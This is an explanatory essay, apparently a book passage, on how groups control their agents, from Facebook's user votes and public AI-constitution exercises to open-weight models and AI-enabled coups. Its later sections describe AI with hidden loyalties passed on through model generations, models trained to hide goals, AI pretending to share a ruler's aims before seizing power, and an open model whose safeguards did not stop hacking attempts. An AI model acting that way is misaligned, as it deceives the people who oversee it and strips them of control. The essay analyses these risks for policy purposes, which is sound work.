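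Hiring a large representative doesn't entirely solve the problem either. Many small investors now own shares through funds, which vote on their behalf. Suppose a fund holds 8% of a company for its clients and charges 0.1% of assets a year. Oversight that raises the company's value by $100 million gives the clients $8 million and the fund $8,000 in extra annual fees, so the fund wouldn't recover the cost of a $10,000 audit in the first year. Lucian Bebchuk, Alma Cohen and Scott Hirst (2017) argue that incentives like these lead fund managers to spend too little on oversight and to defer too much to company managers.

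### Facebook lets its users vote

Facebook tried giving its enormous user base an equal say over the company. After an outcry over its terms of use in early 2009, it promised a sitewide vote on any change that drew more than 7,000 comments. The result would bind the company if more than 30% of users took part (Reason, 2012).

| Vote | Votes cast | Users | Turnout | Votes needed to bind Facebook | Outcome |
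|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2009 | Over 600,000 | Over 200 million | About 0.3% | About 60 million | Voters backed the new terms and Facebook adopted them |
| June 2012 | 342,632 | About 900 million | 0.04% | About 270 million | Most voters opposed the changes and Facebook adopted them |
| December 2012 | 668,872 | Over 1 billion | Just under 0.07% | About 300 million | 88% opposed the changes; Facebook adopted them and ended the votes |

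Turnout in the first vote already showed that the threshold was too high to reach. ABC News' *Facebook's Terms and the Future* quotes a company representative saying that Facebook would consider lowering it, but it was still 30% in 2012. Silicon Republic's headline on the second vote was *Facebook vote gets low turnout, results ignored* (2012). DW's *Facebook in the firing line* (2012) describes the third vote as the largest in the site's history, but turnout would have had to be about 450 times higher for the result to bind the company.

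Critics thought that Facebook had never meant to share control. ITPro's *Facebook vote confirms new terms despite low turnout* reports that researchers called the 2009 vote "democracy theatre". Oxford Internet Institute's *Your voice your vote* calls the last vote a farce, partly because only the 2 million or so users who followed the site's governance page would hear about it. Schrage (2012), writing for Facebook in *Our Site Governance Vote*, disputes this, saying the company told users through emails and their news feeds. The complaint about the quorum is stronger because it doesn't depend on how many users Facebook told.

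Free-riding probably explains part of the low turnout. Few people will read two long legal documents for a one-in-a-billion say in a privacy policy. But users who knew about the quorum had good reason to think that voting was pointless, and we can't tell from the figures how many people abstained for that reason and how many didn't care. The quorum left a simple majority vote with practically no power to act, and it counted every abstention in the company's favour.

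Facebook's users were never really its principals. The company wrote the voting rule, ran the votes and could abolish the system, which it did over the objections of 589,141 voters. A group has little control over its agent when its members' equal say depends on the agent's goodwill, even if many of them vote.

### Asking the public how AI should behave

AI companies have since tried asking about a thousand people instead of everyone. A small sample reduces free-riding, because each participant has much more influence and the organisers can pay them. In 2023 Anthropic and a non-profit, the Collective Intelligence Project, asked 1,002 American adults to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) reports that the participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The organisers removed duplicates, nonsense and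 statements they considered unsuitable, which left 275.

Software sorted participants into two groups with different opinions, and the researchers chose statements by their support in both groups rather than their overall popularity. Each statement's score was the share of the first group that agreed with it multiplied by the estimated share of the second, and the effective cut-off was 0.723. A statement that 90% of both groups supported would score 0.81 and be included, while one with 95% support in one group and 70% in the other would score 0.665 and be excluded. This protects the smaller group from the larger one, but it also gives each member of the smaller group more weight in the result, even though everyone had the same opportunity to vote.

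The researchers then trained a small model on the public's rules and compared it with one trained on the company's. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* reports that the two sets of rules overlapped by roughly 50%. The public's model did equally well on language and mathematics and showed slightly less social bias. Claude, the model Anthropic's customers used, kept a constitution written by the company's employees. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in 2024, it added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights.

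In January 2026 Anthropic published a new, 79-page constitution. In *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2026) complains that it doesn't mention the public exercise or incorporate any of its lessons. His main objection is that the company still decides, and that publishing its reasons makes it more transparent without making it accountable to the people its model affects. His charge that the product side of the company ignored the evidence is a little too strong, given the disability principle. But that principle is a weak counterexample, because it is the only one in three years and the company adopted it by choice.

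OpenAI ran a similar exercise in 2025. More than 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked possible answers to sensitive prompts, and researchers compared their rankings with the Model Spec, which describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave. *Collective alignment* (2025) reports about 80% agreement. OpenAI turned some of the disagreements into proposed changes, which it adopted, deferred or rejected after an internal review. Changes to the most fundamental rules were the least likely to pass. The researchers did not ask participants whether the proposals reflected what they had meant.

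A company can reasonably decline to be bound by such a sample, because a thousand people who can read English have no mandate from everyone else. OpenAI also points out that its participants judged one conversation at a time, so they had no reason to consider whether a permissive rule would allow political manipulation on a huge scale. Still, OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes this work as a way "to help keep humanity in control", and the public does not control the company if the company may decline its advice.

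The exercises have grown larger but no more binding. In December 2025, Anthropic had an AI interviewer ask Claude users about their hopes and fears. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* covers about 80 times as many people as the 2023 exercise, across 159 countries and 70 languages. The participants were consulted but had nothing to vote on.

### Can everyone's influence grow at once?

The evidence so far favours the pessimists, but Tannenbaum offers a reply. He and his colleagues at the University of Michigan measured how much control there was in an organisation separately from how its members divided it. He thought the total could grow, so that workers could gain influence without taking it from their bosses, though he observed that many managers assume the total is fixed. A supervisor and workers who ignore each other have little influence over each other. If they start listening,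 both can gain influence.

To test this, the researchers asked members how much say each rank had in what went on, usually on a scale from 1 to 5. They plotted the answers on a "control graph", with the ranks along the bottom and their influence up the side. The average height of the line shows the total control, and its slope shows how that control is distributed among the ranks. If every rank had the same influence, the line would be flat.

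A comparison of two power plants by Floyd Mann and Richard Hoffman shows how it works. Workers at an older plant and a newer, more automated one gave these ratings:

| | Older plant | Newer plant |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | 2.64 | 3.12 |
| Foremen | 2.42 | 3.51 |
| Front office | 4.56 | 4.48 |
| Average of the three | 3.21 | 3.70 |
| Front office minus workers | 1.92 | 1.36 |

The newer plant had more total control, divided more equally. Workers and foremen had more influence, and the front office had about as much as before. The workers also liked their foremen better, though more workers reported feeling tense or jumpy.

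Other organisations showed a similar pattern. One company had 31 departments that did much the same work. Employees in the most productive third of these departments rated the influence of workers, supervisors and managers higher than employees in the least productive third did. High-selling insurance agencies differed from low-selling ones in the same way. In more than 100 local branches of the League of Women Voters, members had more influence in effective branches than in ineffective ones, and leaders had no less. But a study of 30 car dealerships found no such relationship, perhaps because car salesmen compete with each other more than they cooperate.

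In one study, members of the most effective union had more say than members of the least effective, but they also behaved more alike and were under more pressure to conform. Tannenbaum notes that the person who controls more "is not controlled less". Part of the total control shown on the graph is therefore members' control over one another, which is different from a group's control over its agents or over the outside world.

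### How far to trust the ratings

Most of these results rest on what members said about influence, and people in a successful department may simply feel that everyone there matters. Success could also give members more influence, if managers listen more when things are going well. An important strength of the studies is that the measures of performance came from the company's records and the League's national office, not from the members themselves. In the power plants, supervisors also largely agreed with the workers' ratings. But members usually know how well their organisation is doing, and this can affect their answers.

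The same worry applies to later research on participation at work. John Wagner and Richard Gooding (1987) pooled many such studies and found much stronger links between participation and its supposed benefits when the same people reported on both. When the two were measured independently, the links were mostly small.

An experiment with about 200 clerks comes closer to showing cause and effect. The company let them make decisions that their superiors had previously made, such as those about work assignments, holidays and overtime. The clerks reported that they had gained influence without a corresponding loss for their supervisors, and their morale and productivity rose. But productivity also rose in a comparison group whose clerks lost control, although their morale and loyalty fell. Tannenbaum doubted that the second arrangement could last. He may be right, but the experiment is better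 evidence that sharing control raises morale than that it raises productivity.

A change in German law has since made possible a test that doesn't depend on impressions. Until 1994, certain German companies had to give workers a third of the seats on their supervisory boards. A reform then removed the requirement for small companies founded later but kept it for older ones. Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining (2021) compared companies founded just before and just after the change. Those with worker seats invested no less and, if anything, had more capital. Wages hardly differed, so a third of the seats may not have given workers much real influence.

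These findings count against the belief that bosses must lose whatever workers gain. They don't refute the free-rider argument, because the groups studied were much smaller than the ones it concerns. In a department of 40 people, each member's share of any improvement is 2.5%, far above the 0.01% needed to pay for the audit, and everyone can see who isn't doing their share of the work. The managers in the best departments gained influence by listening to their staff, and nobody can listen to ten million people that way. The organisations weren't made up of equals either, since front offices and union leaders kept plenty of influence. The studies therefore support giving people at the bottom more of a say, but provide almost no evidence about what would happen if everyone had an equal say.

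## Is powerful AI easier to control when few people have it?

An equal say over AI doesn't require giving everyone the AI, just as voters can decide a country's nuclear policy without each owning a reactor. But access still affects control, because people who can run a powerful AI system can use it in ways no vote approved, and everyone else depends on them.

The dispute over access is mostly about open-weight models. A model's weights are the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output, and some developers publish them. Anyone with enough computing power can then run the model, modify it and keep it permanently. Users of a closed model send their requests to the developer's computers, so the developer can refuse a request or cut off a user.

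### The argument for very few holders

Some people who worry about power concentration still think it would be safer if very few people had the most powerful AI, because AI differs from earlier kinds of power. A rifle gives its owner a fixed amount of power, and a country that wants a bigger army needs years, money and the cooperation of many people. An AI system that could design better AI or invent new weapons might let its owner turn a little power into a lot, quickly and in secret. That might upset a balance between owners of such systems within a month, whereas a balance between armies can last for decades.

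If any holder of powerful AI could cause a catastrophe, each additional holder adds to the risk. Some may be vicious, and others may build a misaligned system, one that pursues goals its makers didn't intend. If each holder independently has a 0.1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe, the yearly chance of at least one is about 0.5% with five holders and 63% with 1,000.

Good defences would lower that figure, but to make 1,000 holders as safe as five, they would have to prevent 99.5% of catastrophes. The argument's supporters doubt that this is possible, because defenders must prepare for weapons nobody has invented yet, while an attacker needs only one that works. Holders who fear each other would also be tempted to strike first.

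The alternative is to catch people before they build the weapons. Somebody would have to monitor laboratories, workshops and computers, more and more closely as the equipment got smaller and cheaper. Whoever ran that surveillance would have the concentrated power that wide access was meant to prevent.

This argument applies only to AI that could rapidly improve itself or create weapons that threaten civilisation, so a person can accept it and still want everyone to have today's weaker models, as its more careful supporters do. They would rather slow AI down than either limit powerful AI to a few people or distribute it widely, and they admit that their conclusions are very uncertain. Their argument also depends on the few people who hold powerful AI behaving tolerably once nobody can challenge them, which is a separate question.

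The claim about striking first is the weakest part of the argument. If one developer could defeat all its rivals in a single attack, the first to gain that ability could also stop anyone else from catching up, so many developers wouldn't hold powerful AI for long. If no developer could do that, a first strike would be much less tempting. The dangerous case is in between, where an attack might succeed but with terrible losses, and cautious people hold back but a reckless one eventually attacks. Nuclear weapons have been in roughly that position for decades. Nine countries have them and nobody has used one in war since 1945, which is mildly reassuring but is little evidence of what would happen with thousands of holders.

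The arithmetic also gives every catastrophe the same weight. If one of five holders uses powerful AI against everyone else, the other four may be able to resist. With only one holder, misuse has the fewest chances to occur, but the world is least protected if it does because no other holder can resist.

### Are a few developers easier to regulate?

A simpler argument for limiting powerful AI to a few holders is that governments can monitor them. Elizabeth Seger, who led the paper on the meanings of "democratising AI", said in a Carnegie Council interview that the most convincing case she had heard for corporate control was that three or four companies are easier to identify and regulate than a crowd if a model is extremely dangerous. She wasn't sure she believed it.

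An inspector can visit four AI companies more easily than four thousand. But those four will be rich, will know more about their models than the inspector does, and will be hard to shut down if half the economy runs on them.

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre describes "an acute tension" between decentralising AI and keeping it safe and under human control. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, other people can train away its safeguards, so any open model with safeguards will almost certainly have a copy without them. He also doubts that open models would spread power very far, because Microsoft, Apple and Google still dominate the market for operating systems after decades of free alternatives. On this view, publishing a powerful model's weights could make AI much less safe while doing very little to decentralise it.

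Aguirre thinks nobody, not even a small group, should build AI that is autonomous, general and smarter than people, partly because he doubts that its owners could control it. He says a person in charge of a superintelligent system would be like a fern in charge of General Motors. He also expects that a country or company close to building such a system would frighten its rivals into trying to steal or destroy it. If so, limiting such AI to a few people is dangerous even if all of them are competent and well-meaning.

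For weaker AI, Aguirre wants to centralise risk management while spreading the capability and the profits. He suggests public or non-profit developers, payments to the people whose data trained the models, public shareholdings in AI companies, and AI assistants with a legal duty to put their users first. Most of these proposals give people access or income, but only public development under democratic oversight, or ownership with voting rights, would give them a say.

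To address the worry about surveillance, Aguirre also proposes monitoring chips instead of people, which would be far less intrusive. One company makes the machines that etch advanced chips, and another manufactures most of the chips that AI needs. Governments could require chips that report how much computing they do and stop working unless someone keeps renewing their permission. The permission could need signatures from several parties, which would make dangerous computing hard to start and easy to stop. This approach may not last, though, since Aguirre himself expects limits on computing to become harder to maintain as chips get cheaper and algorithms improve.

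### The argument for spreading AI widely

Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works on safety at OpenAI, takes the other side in *All Watched Over* (2026). He compares today's AI systems with the mainframe computers of the 1960s. Mainframes were huge and expensive, and many on the left hated them as part of the military-industrial complex. Some Californian hobbyists thought small, cheap computers could free people instead. Their movement led to the Apple II and the personal computer.

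Barak concedes that AI is heading the other way. Developers make models more intelligent by using more computing power, data and electricity, so the systems keep getting bigger. He worries that the few who can afford them will capture all the economic value, or that people will hand control to the AI for a commercial or military advantage. But he denies that the link between intelligence and computing power determines who should be in charge. Legislators, he says, can still decide how much efficiency or safety to trade for people's freedom.

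Barak answers the safety argument with two examples from history. America did have Soviet spies when Senator McCarthy was hunting for them, and the National Security Agency was dealing with real terrorists when Edward Snowden exposed its surveillance. He thinks, in hindsight, that the loss of liberty wasn't worth it in either case. He would invest in safeguards and test how large the risks are and how well the safeguards work, but he wouldn't try to eliminate every risk, because the attempt would fail and take away people's freedom.

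Barak wants no one to have a monopoly on intelligence, including a benevolent AI. He says the United States did well for 250 years because of its checks and balances, even though its presidents were not all saints or geniuses. He also rejects concentrating power now to share it later. Violent revolutions often end in authoritarian governments, and he suspects that a centralised route to a decentralised future would end the same way. This is a good objection to letting a small group hold powerful AI only until the danger has passed, because that group would probably decide when it had passed.

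The historical comparison is less convincing. Americans could discover that McCarthy had gone too far and correct it, because the spies never threatened to destroy the country suddenly. Learning about a risk from experience works badly if the first failure is irreversible. Barak also doesn't explain how AI would become small and cheap. The Chinese company Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model at the start of December 2026, has about 3 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte per parameter, it would need about 1.5 terabytes of memory, dozens of times what a good laptop has. Publishing it gives access to companies, universities and governments, and individuals mostly get access through them.

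In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call limiting who has powerful AI "nonproliferation", and they think it would fail. Many organisations already know how to build capable models, the cost keeps falling, and a criminal can ignore a licensing law. Governments would need unprecedented international cooperation to enforce the limits. A society that relied on keeping the technology secret would have few other defences when the secret got out.

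Narayanan and Kapoor would put most of the effort into resilience, the ability to withstand attacks and recover from them. In their example of email fraud, an AI model asked to write a persuasive message usually has no information about whether the sender is a salesman or a thief, so training it to refuse accomplishes little. The email provider can see that the message came from a suspicious address and went to ten thousand people, so it is better placed to stop the fraud. Such defences work whichever model the thief used, and also against thieves who write their own emails.

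Their case depends on having time, and they expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did. They acknowledge that nonproliferation would appeal to someone who expected superintelligence. So the two sides disagree more about what kind of AI is coming, and how soon, than about the right policy for a given kind.

### How long a restriction lasts

If the best models stay closed, the public still gets similar open-weight models within months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the delay by taking an open-weight model's score and looking up when a publicly available closed model first reached it. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Several earlier open models were 71 to 130 days behind when they came out.

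Other estimates are longer. The research group Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gets 4.4 months by comparing the length of the tasks that models can complete. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, campaigns for open AI, but its figure is close to Epoch's. *How far behind are open models?* finds a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. One likely reason is that developers tune their models to the public tests. If so, the longer figure better reflects what the models can do.

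These figures all exclude unreleased models. Raschka notes that the labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private, so the gap between the public and the best-equipped insiders may be wider than the gap between open and closed products.

Open models lag closed ones by three to ten months, so capabilities now limited to closed models will probably be available for download within a year. Keeping models closed therefore delays wide access but doesn't prevent it. The delay can still be useful if people spend it preparing.

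### Does attack outrun defence?

Most of the current evidence on this question concerns hacking. In July 2026, British and American government testers tested Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, and the best American models got to step 28.5 with their safeguards switched off. In a separate test of 41 flaws in the software behind Google's Chrome browser, K3 never took full control of the target, while the best models did so about 20 times.

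The testers still found reasons for concern, because K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks and it completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that K3 can break into small, weakly defended business systems by itself if someone directs it to and gives it a way in. The simulated network had no defenders watching for intruders, so a real company with a competent security team should be better able to stop such an attack.

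When programmers fix a security flaw in an open-source program, they often publish the new code before users receive the update, which shows attackers where the flaw is. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 report in which GLM 5.3, a newer open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, turned such fixes in Firefox into working attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each. Attackers had the advantage here only because the developers published the fixes early. Developers could keep security fixes private until the update ships, as Narayanan and Kapoor would presumably advise.

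Wide access helps defenders too. According to the Reuters report *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026), Moonshot argues that open-weight models let more organisations inspect and secure their own software, including old systems that receive little attention. The argument serves Moonshot's interests, but it is probably true. A company that finds a flaw before hackers can fix it for every customer at once.

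New viruses are harder to defend against than hacking, because nobody can protect 8 billion people with an overnight update, and vaccines take months to develop and distribute. Better ventilation and stockpiled masks would help against many different viruses, but most countries have done little to provide either. Whether attack beats defence probably depends on the technology, so someone could consistently want hacking tools spread fairly widely and expertise in engineering viruses kept to a few.

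### Can weaker AI in many hands check stronger AI in few?

Supporters of wide access hope that ordinary people's AI would restrain the companies and governments with the best systems. The gap between open and closed models currently looks small enough for this to be plausible. By Mozilla's figures, open models lag closed ones by 4.4 months, and the length of task that closed models can complete doubles every 5.5 months, so closed models can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long.

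That ratio would grow if AI sped up AI research inside the leading companies. If the length of tasks their models can handle doubled every month and open models still trailed by 4.4 months, the leading models could handle tasks 21 times as long as open models could. A leading company can also run far more copies of a model than a university can, so it would have more power even if their models were equally good.

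Opponents of wide access add that anyone strong enough to stop everyone else from building superweapons could also rule them. One reply is that weaker parties can still make oppression difficult, as some Americans say private gun ownership does. But armed citizens restrain a government mostly because its soldiers might die or turn against it, and a government whose force consisted of machines would face neither risk.

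Weaker AI seems more promising for auditing than as a weapon. In the earlier example of an AI service with ten million owners, nobody paid for an audit because each owner stood to gain only $10. If each owner's AI assistant could do the audit for $1, each would gain by asking for it. Finding fraud in accounts can be easier than hiding it, so the assistant might not need to be as capable as the company's system. But the company would still have to open its books, and only a public with some say over the company can make it do that. Access to AI can therefore make an equal say more effective, but it can't adequately replace an equal say.

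### Where to draw the line

Almost everyone in this dispute wants to publish some models and restrict others. The most common proposal for deciding which to restrict is a threshold on the computing power used in training. Seger told the Carnegie Council that computing power is "a terrible proxy" for what a model can do, though she likes that the threshold is clear. She also thinks it needn't entrench the big companies, because small developers below it would avoid the expensive safety tests.

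Developers can also allow some kinds of access and not others. Seger points out that someone who wants to misuse a model mainly needs the weights, because they can retrain it with relatively little data and computing power. Many of the benefits of openness, such as learning how a developer built the model, also require the training code and documentation. Publishing only the weights, as most "open" developers do, therefore creates most of the risk but provides only some of the benefit. A developer could instead let outsiders retrain a model through an interface that keeps the weights on its own computers. That would serve many researchers well, but the developer could still shut them out.

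Moonshot tried to remove the dangerous part of the model. Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro, it took material on cyberattacks out of the training data. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports the results on the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, released version | 81% |
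| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, which matters more for attacks with several stages. If an attack needed five such tasks in a row and each succeeded or failed independently, the cuts would lower its chance of success from 61% to 35%, still far above K3's 0.4%. On single tasks, the cuts cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement over K3, presumably because a model that is very good at writing software is also good at finding flaws in it. Anyone with the weights could also train some of the missing skill back in.

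Moonshot says it aims not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This is a sensible rule for one company, since withholding a model does little good when hackers can already get a better one. But it is flawed as a rule for everyone, because if the frontier includes closed models, any advance by a closed developer that raises it also permits a more dangerous open release.

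Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find security flaws, then delayed publishing its weights because of the risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. In October 2026, China proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malicious software. The United States considered banning open weights but decided against it, according to Mozilla. An American ban alone would have done little to keep open-weight models away from hackers, because the best ones are Chinese and no country can recall a model that people have already downloaded.

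Aguirre expects any AI capability to spread eventually, because it is software and people find it useful. Open models are only months behind, so restricting a model mostly delays everyone else's access to one like it. A few months may be enough to repair the software that a hacking model could attack, but they wouldn't be enough to prepare for AI that could design a pandemic. A government that feared such a system would therefore have to stop everyone from building it, including the few it trusted most.

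## Do the few who control AI stay accountable and in control?

The case for leaving powerful AI to a few people assumes that others can find out what those few are doing, stop them and replace them. It also assumes that the few control the AI. Either assumption can fail without the other. A ruler might fully control AI systems and answer to nobody. Even if a company is well regulated, its AI systems might do things that neither the company nor its regulators want.

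### Leaders who don't need anyone's help

Even dictators need soldiers, tax collectors and workers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that AI more capable than the best human experts could do all these jobs, which would let a very small group, or even one person, seize a country. It describes three ways this could happen.

Leaders could openly make AI loyal to themselves. Suppose an army replaces its soldiers with robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state, and nobody decides which takes priority when the two conflict. A president who wanted the robots to surround parliament would no longer have to persuade any officers to cooperate. AI workers could keep the economy running through a general strike, and after the coup the leader could replace human supporters with AI too. The leader wouldn't need to automate the whole army,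 because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

Opponents can object to openly loyal AI, but AI with a hidden loyalty is harder to oppose because it appears to serve an institution while working for someone else. Forethought thinks the head of an AI company is the person most likely to create it. Once AI did most of the company's research, its head could order the next generation of AI to be secretly loyal, and each generation could pass that loyalty on until the army bought a system that had it. The generals would then be helping the plot without knowing it, and AI would already have replaced the engineers who might have noticed.

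Leaders could also keep the best AI to themselves. A plotter normally needs experts in weapons, computers and politics, and any of them might report the plot. Someone with exclusive access to AI better than everyone else's in these fields could secretly build weapons without human staff, even if the army used no AI. Auditors with weaker AI would also struggle to find hidden loyalties.

All of this requires AI far more capable than any that existed when Forethought published its analysis in April 2025. By then, researchers had trained models to hide a goal until they could act on it, but the deception was crude and easy to detect. Nobody has yet staged such a coup, so the case rests on incentives. AI that is openly loyal to a leader needs the fewest technical advances, and leaders have ordinary reasons to want it. The American government has already pressed Anthropic to drop restrictions on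 how it may use the company's AI.

Automation could also make coups harder, because robots that reliably refused illegal orders would be harder to recruit than human soldiers, who have joined many coups. Much therefore depends on who sets the robots' priorities and who checks them. Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and let no one person command enough of it to stage a coup. It also wants several independent groups to share the most powerful capabilities so that they can keep each other in check. That advice conflicts with the argument for having as few holders as possible. Forethought thinks that a single leading project would be much more dangerous than several equally capable ones, but that the head of any of them could still be a threat.

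### Would a central project give up its power?

Some people hope that a single project could develop powerful AI safely and share control of it later. Critics compare such a project to the One Ring in J.R.R. Tolkien's *The Lord of the Rings*, which corrupts even those who mean to do good with it. Most people behave decently partly because they depend on others, who can complain, leave or retaliate if treated badly. A project far stronger than the rest of the world could ignore such responses, and it would attract people who wanted that kind of power.

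Even well-meaning staff would have a reason to keep control. If they thought their rivals were reckless, handing over power would seem irresponsible, and they could justify almost anything they did to those rivals as the safer option. They might therefore keep power even if everyone in the project had sincerely planned to give it up.

America's monopoly on nuclear weapons is a partial precedent for a central AI project. It suggests that such a project would keep its power, but gives less reason to think it would abuse it. In the Baruch Plan of 1946, the United States proposed to put atomic energy under an international authority and destroy its own bombs, but only after inspections and penalties were in place. The Soviet Union, which was building its own bomb, wanted the Americans to disarm first. Both positions were understandable, and the United States kept its weapons. But it didn't use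 its four-year monopoly to rule the world.

Having two or three projects would help, because each would have to consider how the others might respond, though they could also collude. A single project that licensed its models to many companies would help less, because it could take away their access.

### Does secure power make people better?

An unusual defence of concentrated power, from 2026, is that most people would become better if they controlled an obedient superintelligence, because nobody could remove them. On this view, rulers have been cruel largely because they were insecure, greedy or badly informed. Many faced torture or death if they lost power, they needed their subjects' labour, and their advisers lied to them. A Soviet party chief in Ryazan, for instance, promised to triple meat production and had so many animals slaughtered that production collapsed afterwards.

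A ruler with a loyal and honest superintelligence would have no rivals to fear, wouldn't need anyone's labour and would get far better advice. Making everyone rich would cost the ruler almost nothing, so a little goodwill would be enough motivation, and decades to reflect in safety would probably increase that goodwill. The argument's proponent considers the people most likely to gain such control and puts the chance of a very bad outcome at 1% to 10% if they did gain it, but stresses that this is a very uncertain guess.

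The opposing argument is that people have usually fared worse when their rulers were less accountable to them. King Leopold II of Belgium treated Belgians well while his agents killed and mutilated people in the Congo to extract rubber, which suggests that the subjects' power mattered more than the ruler's character. People aren't safe when their labour isn't needed either, since the early United States had little use for Native Americans' labour and still took their land. Even a benevolent ruler might force a religion or an ideology on everyone. Rulers also like advisers who agree with them, so they might demand a flattering AI and gradually lose touch with reality.

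The optimist can reply that Leopold wanted rubber and the settlers wanted land, while a ruler with superintelligent AI would have plenty of everything. That is a fair reply, and history can't settle much here because nobody has ever held power that was both absolute and secure. Laboratory studies are also limited, since they can give people only a little power for a short time. The optimist points out that most people are kind to the children and pets they have great power over. But parents live among neighbours, teachers and police who can intervene. People also have almost total power over farm animals, and they treat billions of them badly to make meat cheaper. A ruler who could have anything without such mistreatment might end it, or might not care enough to give the order.

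There is better evidence that accountability protects people. Famines killed millions in India under British rule, most recently in 1943, and the country has had none on that scale since independence. The economist Amartya Sen gave much of the credit to elections and a free press, which give a government a strong reason not to let people starve. Better transport and harvests helped too.

Even if the estimate of 1% to 10% is right, that is a high risk to take with something nobody could undo. The optimist also concedes that competition for power favours bad people and makes them worse, and the secure ruler would be whoever had just won that competition. The argument also doesn't show that a few controllers would stay accountable. Everyone else would have to do without accountability and trust the ruler's character and the honesty of the ruler's AI.

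### Who would really be in charge?

A ruler who depends on AI for information, advice and force may not be the one in control. *Automatic Authorities* (Lazar, 2024) argues that if the people who design or deploy a system effectively control it, its power over others is theirs. But the system very likely has power of its own if it can substantially affect people, could have acted otherwise and isn't under anyone else's effective control. It doesn't have to be conscious. By this test, an AI system that chose which reports a dictator saw and which orders to carry out could hold much of the dictator's power.

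Forethought considers a more abrupt version, in which someone stages a coup using AI that only pretends to share their goals. The coup might succeed, and the AI might later seize power for itself. By then the new ruler might have replaced the soldiers and officials who could have resisted the AI.

A large group would be harder to fool than a small one, but only if its members have separate sources of information and a way to raise the alarm. Suppose an AI system misleads everyone who relies on it, and each person independently has a 5% chance of noticing. The chance that at least one person notices is about 23% in a group of five and about 99% in a group of 100. Most of that advantage disappears if all 100 read the same AI-written summary, and whoever does notice still has to convince the rest.

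A small group can hire experts, compare several AI systems and spend all day questioning the answers, which most voters can't do. But a deceptive AI system or a human manipulator has fewer people to win over and can tailor its approach to each of them. If everyone else has lost the power to object, the whole society is bound by any mistake those few people make.

People with great responsibility already ask AI for advice. Chin and colleagues cite an American general who was using ChatGPT in 2025 to help make leadership decisions that affected thousands of soldiers. They warn that people who are short of time, or unsure whether they have the authority to intervene, often defer to flawed recommendations. Strategic advice is particularly risky because a bad strategy can go unnoticed for years, while a bad delivery schedule fails the same week. Chin and colleagues would therefore let AI help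 set operational goals, with people checking them, but leave strategic goals to people.

Relying on AI can also leave people less able to check it. In one set of trials, people practised fraction problems with an AI assistant, which the researchers then took away without warning. These people solved 57% of the test problems, compared with 73% for people who had never had the assistant. Running a country is very different from solving fraction problems, but a small group that had dismissed its human experts would have nobody left who could do the work or tell whether the AI was doing it well.

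### Everyone's AI failing at once

The 2025 figure of 88% for three companies' share of the business market came from the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, and it measured what businesses spent on models through programming interfaces, not how much they used them. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026) shows that spending has since become more concentrated:

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40% | 55% |
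| OpenAI | 27% | 31% |
| Google | 21% | 9% |
| Together | 88% | 95% |

The change is larger than the total shows, because one company now takes more than half. The chance that two of these dollars, picked at random, both went to the same one of the three companies rose from about 28% in 2025 to about 41% in 2026.

Menlo Ventures invests in Anthropic, so it has an interest in the result. Its report draws on a survey of nearly 400 American business decision-makers, according to *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (岳, 2026). Spending figures also overstate how much businesses depend on the three companies. Open-source models receive only 4% of the money but do 19% of the work, partly because they cost about a fifth as much to use.

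Concentration needn't make failures more common, but it makes them happen together. If 100 firms each had a 1% chance of losing their AI on any given day, an average of one firm a day would lose it. If every firm had its own supplier, the chance of ten or more losing their AI on the same day would be less than one in ten million. If 55 firms shared one supplier and 31 shared another, there would be a 2% chance each day that at least 31 firms lost their AI at once, and the other firms could hardly cover for them.

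A shared flaw that left every system running would be more dangerous than an outage because it would be harder to notice, especially if institutions that are supposed to check one another used the same AI. For example, a regulator might ask a model whether a company's safety report was sound when the company had used the same model to write it. The regulator's judgement would then not be independent of the company's. A hidden loyalty in the leading supplier's model could influence the company, the regulator and the court that heard the case in the same way.

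### Eleven people at Anthropic

Anthropic became a publicly traded company in November 2026. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains who can vote on what. The most important classes of shares are these:

| Class | Holder | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, and the founders as individuals | At most 49.9% in total | Yes |
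| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% on almost everything | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |

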